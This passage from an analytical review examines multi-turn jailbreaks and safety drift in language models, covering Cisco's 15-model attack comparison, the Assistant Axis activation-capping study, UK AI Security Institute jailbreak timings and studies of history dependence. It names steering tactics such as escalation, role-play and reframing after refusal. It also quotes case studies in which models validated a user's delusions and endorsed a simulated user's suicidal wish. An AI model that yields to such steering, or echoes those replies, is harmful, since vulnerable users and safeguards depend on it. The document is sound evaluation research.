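Some of the most striking gains come from tests on other kinds of distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% for the August model to 93% for the October one in a test on delusions, psychosis and mania, and from 51% to 98% in a test on emotional reliance. Language models graded the replies in both tests. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which guaranteed a low starting score. A model that was no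 better overall but failed on different cases would also have scored higher than the August model.

The clinicians' ratings don't depend on an automated grader, but the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of replies. (Two people judging replies as good or bad by tossing coins would agree on half.) OpenAI also estimates that bad replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use. It introduced other safeguards over that period, including a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models, so the drop can't all be attributed to better training.

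All these figures come from OpenAI, which makes the product being tested. There are few independent replications, and outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's tests on long conversations because they don't have the conversations, their lengths or the grading rules.

### The Assistant Axis

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for what changes inside it during such conversations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. None was a leading model even then, and none used the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models do before answering.

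As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt. A judge model threw out answers that weren't in character. The team then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each character, and did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary vector and the average of the others:

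$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \bar{h}_j$$

Here *N* is the number of character vectors and each $\bar{h}$ is an average of activations. Projecting the activations from a new reply onto *v* gives a number that is high when the model is in its usual assistant character and low when it is closer to another.

The direction also affects the model's behavior. When Lu and colleagues added some of *v* to the activations, the models gave fewer harmful replies to prompts that told them to play a harmful character. When they pushed the activations the other way, the models more readily took on other identities. Qwen, for example, invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

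The team then had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in the assistant range when the subject was coding or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This happened with every tested model and every simulated user. The tested models had no system prompt, so fading attention to one can't explain the movement.

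The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model seems to respond mainly to what the user has just written, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the effect of its training weakens with each message. But the latest message also depends on the earlier conversation. A person who has received twelve intimate replies will probably write a more intimate thirteenth message.

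Moving along the axis isn't harmful in itself. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a character in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further from the assistant end of the axis, but the correlation was moderate (0.39–0.52). The "angel" and "demon" characters were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

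To limit the movement, the team used a method called activation capping. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, τ the lowest projection allowed and *v* the axis, scaled to length 1. The method replaces *h* with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. If τ is 10 and the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3*v* and brings the projection back up to 10. If the projection is already 12, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues set τ at roughly the average for ordinary assistant replies and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

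Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But this figure comes from 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, and none of them was a long conversation with a person in distress. The team also chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these same tests, so the figure may somewhat overstate the effect.

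The evidence on users in distress comes from a handful of case studies. In one, a user became convinced that he was uncovering a new theory of machine consciousness and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen told him, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, a simulated user grew increasingly attached to Llama, which was cautious at first but eventually endorsed her wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen responded cautiously to the theory, and Llama recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. The replay shows how capping changes the model's replies, but not how the conversation would then develop, because the user's messages were fixed in advance. A user who received a cautious reply might have written something different next, or left.

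Most of the users in this study were language models, and this reliance on simulated users is the main weakness of research on conversations with people in distress. People check that the transcripts sound natural, but a model playing a lonely person may reveal more, or sooner, than a lonely person would. The simulations also leave out users who return the next evening after a bad day. Lu and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with human users, but that would be hard to do ethically with people in crisis, who matter most here.

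### A protective prompt on a harmful assistant

Neither OpenAI's tests nor the work on the Assistant Axis shows what a system prompt can do for a user in distress. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, tested this more directly by building assistants that behave badly and then trying to correct them with a prompt. (The "steering" in the title is a change to the model's activations and has nothing to do with a user's choice of messages.)

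They started from a published list of ways chatbots fail people in crisis, such as playing down distress, feeding paranoia or validating feelings without offering guidance. For each failure, they found a direction in the model's activations by comparing answers that showed it with answers that didn't. They then added up to eight of these directions at once while the model wrote. Adding so many can turn the output into nonsense, so they first removed the parts of each direction that lay outside the model's normal range of activity.

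GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). On about 2,000 single messages, the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.3 and its most altered version averaged 3.1. On 112 conversations of 20 turns, the averages were 4.1 and 2.3. The unaltered model's scores stayed high throughout, while the altered model's fell markedly after the second turn. A harmful tendency that looks moderate in one reply can therefore get much worse once the model builds on its own bad replies.

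The normal model's steady scores are less reassuring than they seem. The researchers took a message that a real person had written all at once and fed it to the model one sentence per "turn". The person never saw a reply, so the test couldn't capture a model's agreement drawing someone further in, which the families suing OpenAI say happened.

On a standard safety test, the altered Llama gave prohibited content in reply to only 1 of 520 openly harmful requests, compared with 28 for the normal model. A developer who ran only this test would have judged the altered model safer, although it was far worse at answering people in crisis.

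Chia and colleagues had GPT-4o draft ten protective system prompts, then improved them over ten generations by combining and changing the ones that scored best on single messages. They tested the best prompt on 60 conversations of 20 turns. Without a protective prompt, the altered Llama averaged 2.43. Three generic safety prompts brought the average to 2.38, 2.62 and 2.66, and the evolved prompt to 2.88.

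The best prompt closed about a quarter of the gap to the normal model's score of 4.1, though that score comes from the larger set of conversations. The average reply still scored below 3, the level at which a reply shows some care but leaves out key safety steps. Part of the evolved prompt's lead may also come from the scoring, since the researchers selected the prompt with the same kind of rubric they later used to test it.

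The alteration tested the prompt severely because it pushed the model towards harmful replies at every token. A model that drifts on its own may be easier to keep safe with a prompt. OpenAI's hotline example describes a model that gives the right answer at first but stops doing so many messages later. Chia and colleagues could not test whether a protective prompt prevents this, because their normal model never drifted.

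## How often deliberate steering succeeds

Researchers sort deliberate steering into a few broad kinds: gradual escalation, splitting a task into parts, role-play, reframing a request after a refusal, and keeping the context ambiguous. Conley and Chang (2026) tested all five on 15 models in *Proprietary Problems*, a paper for the technology company Cisco. On average across the models, gradual escalation succeeded least often, in 20% of attacks, and role-play most often, in 30%. Success varied far more between models, with a gap of about 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models within each kind of steering.

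### Human testers in 2024

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), showed that a defence's score can depend heavily on who attacks it. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI developers, had people attack models that researchers had fitted with extra defences. Automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against these defences. The human testers, who could use several turns, succeeded on more than 70% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection.

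Short conversations were enough for the testers. Their 537 jailbreaks contain 2,912 prompts, an average of between five and six each. They also extracted hazardous biological knowledge from models that had been trained to forget it, so the knowledge was evidently still there.

The study can't show how much the extra turns contributed, because the people could send several messages while the programs sent only one. A person limited to a single message might also have beaten the programs. Still, the single-digit rates were a very poor guide to how these defences would fare against people.

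### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

Conley and Chang first tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In a November 2025 report, they found these models two to ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single prompts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The highest multi-turn success rate was 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2, the news site DIGIT reported.

Conley and Chang's May 2026 study covers closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090. Their multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, and the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product usually has, so their results apply to safety fine-tuning but not to system prompts.

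The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Single prompts | Attacks over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Five Claude models (range) | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
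| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Attempts to get around GPT-5.4's safeguards succeeded about nine times as often over several turns as with a single prompt. A buyer comparing only single-prompt scores would have ranked it far ahead of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, even though multi-turn attempts succeeded less often against Nova 2 Lite than against any other model in the study.

All three Nova models did better over several turns, and Conley and Chang don't explain why. This may be partly because the two tests used different material. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and many of the single prompts follow fixed templates. A model that is vulnerable to one template can score badly on single prompts but hold up well when the attacker does something else. The gap between the two columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, for either Nova or Gemini.

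An attack can also fail because the model is bad at the task. The test counts an attack as successful only if the attacker gets what it was after, so a muddled reply counts as a failed attack. This might help explain why multi-turn attacks succeeded only about half as often against the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (12.2%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.6%) as against GPT-5.4.

Grok allows the cleanest comparison in the study because its developer, xAI, offers the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of steering over several turns from 88.3% to 43.5%. People using a service built on Grok would usually not know which setting the deployer had chosen.

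The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so the usual formula gives Claude Opus 4.5's 11.2% a margin of error of roughly 3 points either way. That formula assumes the attacks are independent, but they came in about 97 conversations per model, and attacks within one conversation may tend to succeed or fail together. Treating only the conversations as independent would widen the margin to about 6 points. With that margin, the ranking among the Claude models could easily be chance, though Gemini's rise from 18% to 73% is too large to be.

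Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits if buyers conclude that models need outside protection. Its team also wrote the attacks and used its own labelling process to determine which ones succeeded. But Chang's public claims for such products are modest. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, she said that guardrails around a model reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

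According to DIGIT, Cisco concluded that none of the closed models "can be characterised as safe under iterative attack". This is true if "safe" means never failing, but every model also failed on some single prompts. The failure rates are more useful, though they describe models that developers have since replaced.

### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has followed GPT-5.4 with GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, and British government testers have examined the newest model's hacking ability, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fullest account of resistance to steering is about GPT-6 Astra.

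OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two jailbreak tests, both run without the classifiers and other safeguards in the finished product. One uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Astra refused at high rates. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

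The other test uses attackers that talk to the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. OpenAI gives an attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so passing gets harder as *n* grows. Astra did better than earlier models here too, although the attackers used in its training were quite different. This is better evidence of real improvement than a high score against familiar attackers would be.

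OpenAI reports a 99.99% success rate at resisting users' attempts to override system or developer instructions. If this is a share of single messages, as in the neighbouring test, it allows one failure in 10,000 messages, or about one in 200 conversations of 50 messages. The attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist them. The figure therefore shows resistance to the kind of attack used in training, and a person with a different approach might succeed more often.

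Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Claude Opus 4.8 in conversations of several turns, although Opus 5 sometimes gave longer and more detailed replies than is desirable when users asked how to reduce the harm of something risky. In a new multi-turn test of election integrity, Opus 5 produced fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service. The safety instructions in that prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, in both conversations and single messages, compared with no system prompt. Cisco tested the Claude models without these instructions, so its rates may overstate how often steering would work on claude.ai.

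### Stored conversations and live attackers

OpenAI's two jailbreak tests differ in whether the attacker can respond to the model. A stored test sends every model the same prewritten messages. In an adaptive test, a person or program reads the model's replies and can adjust the next message.

The choice of stored prompts can make a new model look better than it is. The prompts in OpenAI's fixed set came from attackers who were trying to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI says this is why those models score lower. Its tests involving users in distress had the same bias.

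Stored conversations have a further problem, because the user's messages were written in reply to a different version of the assistant. Suppose the bank from the earlier example tests a new version by replaying the customer's messages from its ten-turn conversation. At turn 6, the new version lists the fees and recommends nothing. In the stored message for turn 9, the customer asks it to confirm a remark it never made, so it corrects her, and the bank records a pass. A live customer would have noticed the missing recommendation at turn 6 and might have tried something else.

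The bank could store the old assistant's replies as well and ask the new version only for the last reply. The new version would then have to continue a conversation that contains a recommendation it might never have given. It could fail this test even if it would have handled the whole conversation well, so testing with stored transcripts can wrongly indicate a weakness as well as miss a real one.

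An attacker also learns from refusals and can keep trying. If a model fails on exactly one of 100 ways of asking for something, a stored test with 50 of them, picked at random, has an even chance of missing the failure. If the test includes it, the measured failure rate is 2%. An attacker with time to try all 100 always succeeds, and one who notices which refusals are hesitant may need far fewer. Adding more single prompts to the test only partly solves this problem. AILuminate, an industry benchmark that Conley and Chang discuss, has more than 43,000 adversarial prompts but no conversations.

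Stored tests are useful for comparing models, since every model faces the same difficulty, and for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned. OpenAI uses them this way. But a better score may partly reflect a more capable model rather than a more resistant one. Conley and Chang cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on static tests of resistance to attack closely track a model's general ability, while scores on adaptive tests track it much less.

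Adaptive tests don't automatically put models on an equal footing, because the results also depend on the attackers' skill. If Anthropic's attackers are better than OpenAI's, Anthropic's model will look worse, and when a company improves its attackers, its next model may seem less resistant to attack than the last. Two adaptive success rates are comparable only if the same attackers produced both with the same budget.

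### Hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak for a system. This is much harder than getting one bad reply, because the method must work across many malicious requests and get answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier system and more than 7 hours to get them from the later one, about 40 times as long. The later system is far harder to jailbreak, but the Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so none of them is immune.

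The 40-fold difference arose partly because the experts broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the later system. Anyone who copied that new attack might also need only minutes.

Safety fine-tuning accounts for only part of the seven hours. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress to several added safeguards, including better safety training and programs that monitor conversations as they happen. Its experts also had two years of practice by then, and it expects a novice would have taken far longer.

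Protection varies widely by subject and by company. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said the team needed about 5 hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Model developers don't give special protection to the subject of the bank's rule against recommending funds, so 10 minutes is probably the better guide to how long the rule would last against an expert.

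Davies attributes the progress mainly to the money and work companies have put into safeguards, and the competition data support him. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

Davies calls the time a team takes to break a system "a pretty rough metric". That time depends on the team's experience and luck, and he says attackers have become more sophisticated whenever defenders have made progress. A system that takes a team 7 hours to break today might have taken the same team much longer two years earlier, so the raw hours may understate how much safeguards have improved.

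Later tests had similar results. The institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards.

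*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave that help for under $300, which would deter casual users but few people with a serious plan. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, though someone might still be able to break them.

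### Three rates from one log

A success rate can count replies, conversations or goals, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. Suppose testers pursue 10 prohibited goals, with 5 conversations per goal and 10 replies per conversation. That makes 50 conversations and 500 replies, and a judge marks 20 of the replies as prohibited. The table shows two ways those 20 replies could be spread.

| Where the 20 prohibited replies occur | Per message | Per conversation | Per goal |
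|---|---|---|---|
| In 12 conversations, covering 6 goals | 4% | 24% | 60% |
| In 4 conversations, all for the same goal | 4% | 8% | 10% |

In the first row, a developer could truthfully report a success rate of 4% per message, and a critic could report 60% from the same log. The second row has the same rate per message, but the model is much safer because the testers never succeeded on nine of their ten goals. Readers can't calculate one rate from another without knowing how the model's failures cluster.

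The rate per goal also depends on how many conversations the testers run for each goal. Increasing the number from five to 20 could raise the rate but not lower it, even if the other two rates stayed the same. A rate per goal therefore means little without the number of attempts.

The published figures use different units. Scale AI's rate of over 70% is a share of goals. For its tests with simulated users in distress, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policies. OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test is closer to a rate per goal, because the model fails if the attacker succeeds once within the test's limits.

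None of these units measures how much harm a reply could do, so a mildly rude joke and working instructions for an attack each count as one success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has published a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

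Cisco's rates don't exactly fit any column of the table because Conley and Chang count attacks, with an average of 4.8 per conversation. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. If every conversation had the average number of attacks, the share of conversations with at least one success would be between about 11%, if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and about 54%, if no conversation had more than one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share would be at least 73% under the same assumption.

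## Whether the history or the number of attempts does the damage

Attacks on most of the models that Cisco tested succeeded more often over several turns than with a single prompt. The earlier turns may change how a model answers, so that it grants a request it would have refused at the start. Or a longer conversation may just give the user more attempts, each with the same small chance of success. The difference matters to a deployer because starting a fresh conversation removes the effect of the earlier turns but doesn't limit how many times a user can try.

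History dependence is the effect of earlier turns on the next reply when the latest message is the same. With *s* for the system prompt, *h* for the earlier turns and *q* for the latest message, it is

$$\Delta(h) = P(\text{prohibited reply} \mid s, h, q) - P(\text{prohibited reply} \mid s, q)$$

If only the number of attempts matters, Δ is zero for every history.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

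The earlier calculation of failures per conversation also applies to an attacker's attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% over ten attempts and 64% over twenty. These figures would be the same for a model with no access to earlier turns, so a rise from 5% on single messages to 40% over ten rounds is no evidence that the conversation history weakened the model's safeguards.

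Repeated attempts alone could produce gaps about as large as some published ones. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single messages and 86% over five turns and attributes the difference to gradual steering, but at least one of five independent attempts at 35% would succeed 88% of the time. To avoid this problem, *SEMA-Auto* (2026) scores only the last turn of each attack, on the grounds that counting a success at any of *N* turns is like giving a single-message attacker *N* attempts.

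A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, it will flag at least one reply in 10% of conversations with five replies and in 64% of those with fifty, even if the model never breaks a rule. Real judges can do much worse than 2%. For *MultiBreak*, a collection of 10,389 multi-turn test conversations, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people check the labels from Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier. Llama Guard had wrongly flagged between 0% and 60% of the harmless replies, depending on which model wrote them.

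This calculation can also exaggerate the effect of repetition, because tries at the same goal are rarely independent. Suppose a model always gives in on 5 of 100 goals and never on the other 95. Attacks then succeed on 5% of goals after one try and still only 5% after twenty. Real models fall between this case and full independence. Song and colleagues took the jailbreaks that Scale AI's human testers had written in 2024 and replayed them against GPT-4.1 mini. By Llama Guard's labels, 40% worked on the first try, 50% within five tries and 56% within ten. If each try had been independent, with a 40% chance of success, 92% would have worked within five.

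Replaying a fixed script is a weak form of persistence, though. The only way to know how much extra attempts help is to give a single-message attacker the same number.

### Multi-turn attacks against resampled single messages

*Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) compared automated multi-turn attacks on GPT-4, Claude and Gemini models with repeated single-turn attacks. After accounting for what an attacker learns from refusals, it found that the two did about equally well. Most of the apparent advantage of a conversation therefore came, for these attackers, from having more attempts.

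That doesn't mean the earlier turns had no effect. A refusal that stays in the context may make another refusal more likely, while a cooperative reply may make one less likely, and the two effects could cancel out in the total. The result also depends on the attackers. A program that uses its turns badly will do no better than one that starts afresh each time, but a skilled person might. The paper is also limited evidence about drift or users in distress, since neither involves repeated attempts.

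*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) also found that whether interactive testing worked better over several turns or with single messages depended on the task and the model. Later turns always revealed some new failures, so a tester who wants to find as many kinds of failure as possible has a reason to use them, whether the history or the number of attempts is the cause.

Unequal test conditions explain a good part of the high published attack success rates. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reran five multi-turn attack methods on the same 159 harmful goals. Under their original settings, with up to 50 messages to the model and each method's own judge, the methods succeeded on 24% to 81% of goals against GPT-5. The rates fell to between 8% and 25% when the methods were allowed at most ten messages and no restarts, and a success counted only if three judges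 agreed.

The ranking also changed. The method that had scored 81% dropped to third place with 11%, while the one that had been last with 24% rose to second with 18%. For some methods, the choice of judge mattered more than the message budget. One fell from 71% to 12% on GPT-5 when all three judges had to agree, but only to 65% when its messages were limited.

With these conditions equal, most of the remaining differences came from how each method writes its messages, and fewer from its rules for retrying or restarting. The two strongest methods both write each message after reading the model's previous reply. Their success could be because the history makes the model more compliant or because the attacker knows more by then. *MT-JailBench* doesn't separate these explanations, and an attacker who sends ten messages still gets ten chances to succeed.

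*MultiBreak* (Song et al.) offers a more direct comparison, though it can't show how much the extra turns contributed. Multi-turn prompts succeeded more often than single-turn prompts written for the same harmful goals, and the gap widened as the number of turns grew. In one category, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by 44.8 points, but that category was among the five where single-turn prompts had done worst, which makes a large gap more likely. Different programs also wrote the two sets of prompts, and the multi-turn set had gone through several rounds in which the team kept the prompts that worked and trained the program on them.

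Comparing long conversations with short ones is also misleading if testers stop at the first success, because failed attempts then run longer and long conversations look safer. In the attacks that *PsychoPass* (2026) analysed, every failed attempt ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average.

### A model's replies over 101 turns

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) avoided this by letting every conversation run its full length and measuring the share of safe replies at each point. Extra chances alone can't lower that share. If every reply had the same independent chance of being unsafe, the fiftieth reply would be just as likely to be safe as the first.

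The experiment used three open-weight models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal. The goal was either specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or dangerous information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis count the opening prompt as depth 0, so the model's replies fall at odd depths. For short conversations, they built ten complete trees for each model and goal. In each tree, the model wrote two alternative replies to the opening prompt, the simulated user wrote two answers to each of those, and so on to depth 11, which gives 2,048 paths. Because the number of paths doubles at every step, they followed single paths for longer conversations. They ran 2,500 of these for each model and goal, to depth 101,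 which is the model's 51st reply.

The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

| Model | Goal | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
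| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

On average, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, then by another 19 points over the next 45 replies.

Llama Guard also rated the simulated user's messages, and it labelled more of them safe as the conversations went on. After about depth 30 to 40, roughly half or more were rated safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies continued to get worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the accumulated history affects the replies. They caution, however, that a follow-up question can look harmless on its own and still pursue the original goal, so a milder message isn't necessarily less effective.

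The rates could fall even if a model's resistance never weakened, because replies are still scored after the first failure. Suppose a model has a constant 5% chance of failing at each reply and never goes back to refusing once it fails. The share of safe replies would fall from 95% at the first reply to 74% at the sixth and 7% at the 51st. This would still be history dependence, since one bad reply leads to others, but a model that had not yet failed would be no more likely to fail at turn 80 than at turn 2.

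The figures don't fit the simplest version of that account, in which every conversation has the same fixed chance of turning unsafe at each reply and never recovers. For the share of safe replies to halve by the sixth reply, that chance would have to be about 11%, which would leave fewer than 1% of replies safe at the 51st. The observed share was 15–44%, depending on the model. Either some conversations recovered after an unsafe reply or some were much more resistant than others. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations record when each conversation first fails and whether it recovers. This would distinguish the two explanations.

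Their reliance on a single automatic judge is a more serious limitation. A constant error rate would shift all the numbers without creating a decline. But if the judge scores more harshly as the conversation gets more hostile, that alone could produce part of the decline. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this possibility for scoring in which the judge is given the full conversation.

Two goals are also too few to show how common the pattern is. The thousands of replies in each tree all descend from the same two first replies, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent replies would. The same model also played both sides, so each speaker may have pulled the other towards its own habits, a problem Ko and Geiping found in debates between models. A human user might have given up or changed tactics.

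Finally, the first reply answers a fixed opening prompt, while later replies answer new messages from the simulated user. The history and the latest message change together, so either could explain the steep early fall.

### The same last message after different histories

To isolate the effect of the history, a researcher has to keep the final message the same and change what comes before it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, did this with STAR, a framework for building and altering steered conversations. Starting from histories designed to make a model comply, they shuffled the earlier parts, shortened them or removed most of them. Each change made the model less likely to comply with the final message. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, especially when it came late in the history or replaced the opening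 part.

This is causal evidence that history matters, at least for the models studied, which date from 2024 and early 2025. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations. Every history began as an attack, so almost any damage to it would probably weaken the attack, and shuffling a conversation may also make the final question harder to understand. STAR does not include a comparison with a neutral history of the same length.

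In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the accumulated history, which turned the attack into a series of single messages. The failure rate fell by 25.5%, from 94% to around 70%. History made the attack more effective, but most of the attack's successes didn't depend on it.

Their measurements inside the model support the same conclusion. A signal in the activations associated with refusal was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, and about −0.01 by the third. Nearly all of the drop came by the first turn, when there was little history and the main change was in how the request was framed.

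A harmless history seems to disturb a refusal signal very little. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a detector based on such a signal responded to 93.0% of harmful requests when they were sent alone and to 89.5% when they followed a harmless exchange on a related topic. But this measures the detector's response rather than the model's reply, and the history was only one exchange long.

The best evidence on replies comes from Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). The title refers to the finding in social psychology that people are more likely to grant a small request after refusing a larger one. Jordan tested nine models on 60 requests for a contentious opinion, each asking the model to single out one real institution for criticism. The request came alone, after a neutral factual question that the model answered, or after a larger version of the same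 request that was designed to be refused. Jordan scored only the last reply in each conversation, so the number of attempts can't explain any difference.

The table shows how often each model gave the opinion.

| Model | Asked directly | After a neutral question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
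| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

For these models and requests, Δ clearly isn't zero, and its sign varies. The same kind of history more than doubled compliance in Opus 5 and almost eliminated it in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A neutral opening made all nine models more cautious, which is evidence against the idea that any additional conversation weakens a safeguard.

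The table also shows that the measured effect of the larger request depends on the baseline. The larger request raised compliance in some models and lowered it in others compared with asking directly. Compared with a neutral history, it raised compliance in all nine models, though by only one point in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if each used a different one of these baselines.

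Jordan counted a reply as compliant only if two judge models agreed that it was. A person also labeled 100 of the replies, and the person's labels matched the judges' in 91% of the cases where the judges agreed with each other. The main weakness is that opinions about an institution are very different from dangerous instructions. When Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, no model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less compliant.

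A model's own replies form half of the history, and researchers can separate their effect from that of the user's messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using completed conversations about ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding, in which the user had revealed the instructions piece by piece. They kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with a bland acknowledgement, and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 2,973 conversations.

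The effect was small, but length doesn't seem to explain it. In a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the short acknowledgement and by 0.068 when the team repeated it to match the original reply's length. The models had evidently been relying on their own earlier mistakes. This can happen without anyone steering the model, although the study didn't test whether the same holds for refusals.

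In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the earliest user messages from multi-turn attacks and found that, on average, about half the messages were enough to get the same score. The removed messages may have helped the attacker work out what to ask without affecting the model.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The bank's assistant from the earlier example shows what a decisive test would look like. The last message is always the customer's question about which fund to buy, and the researchers score one reply per conversation. Only the history varies:

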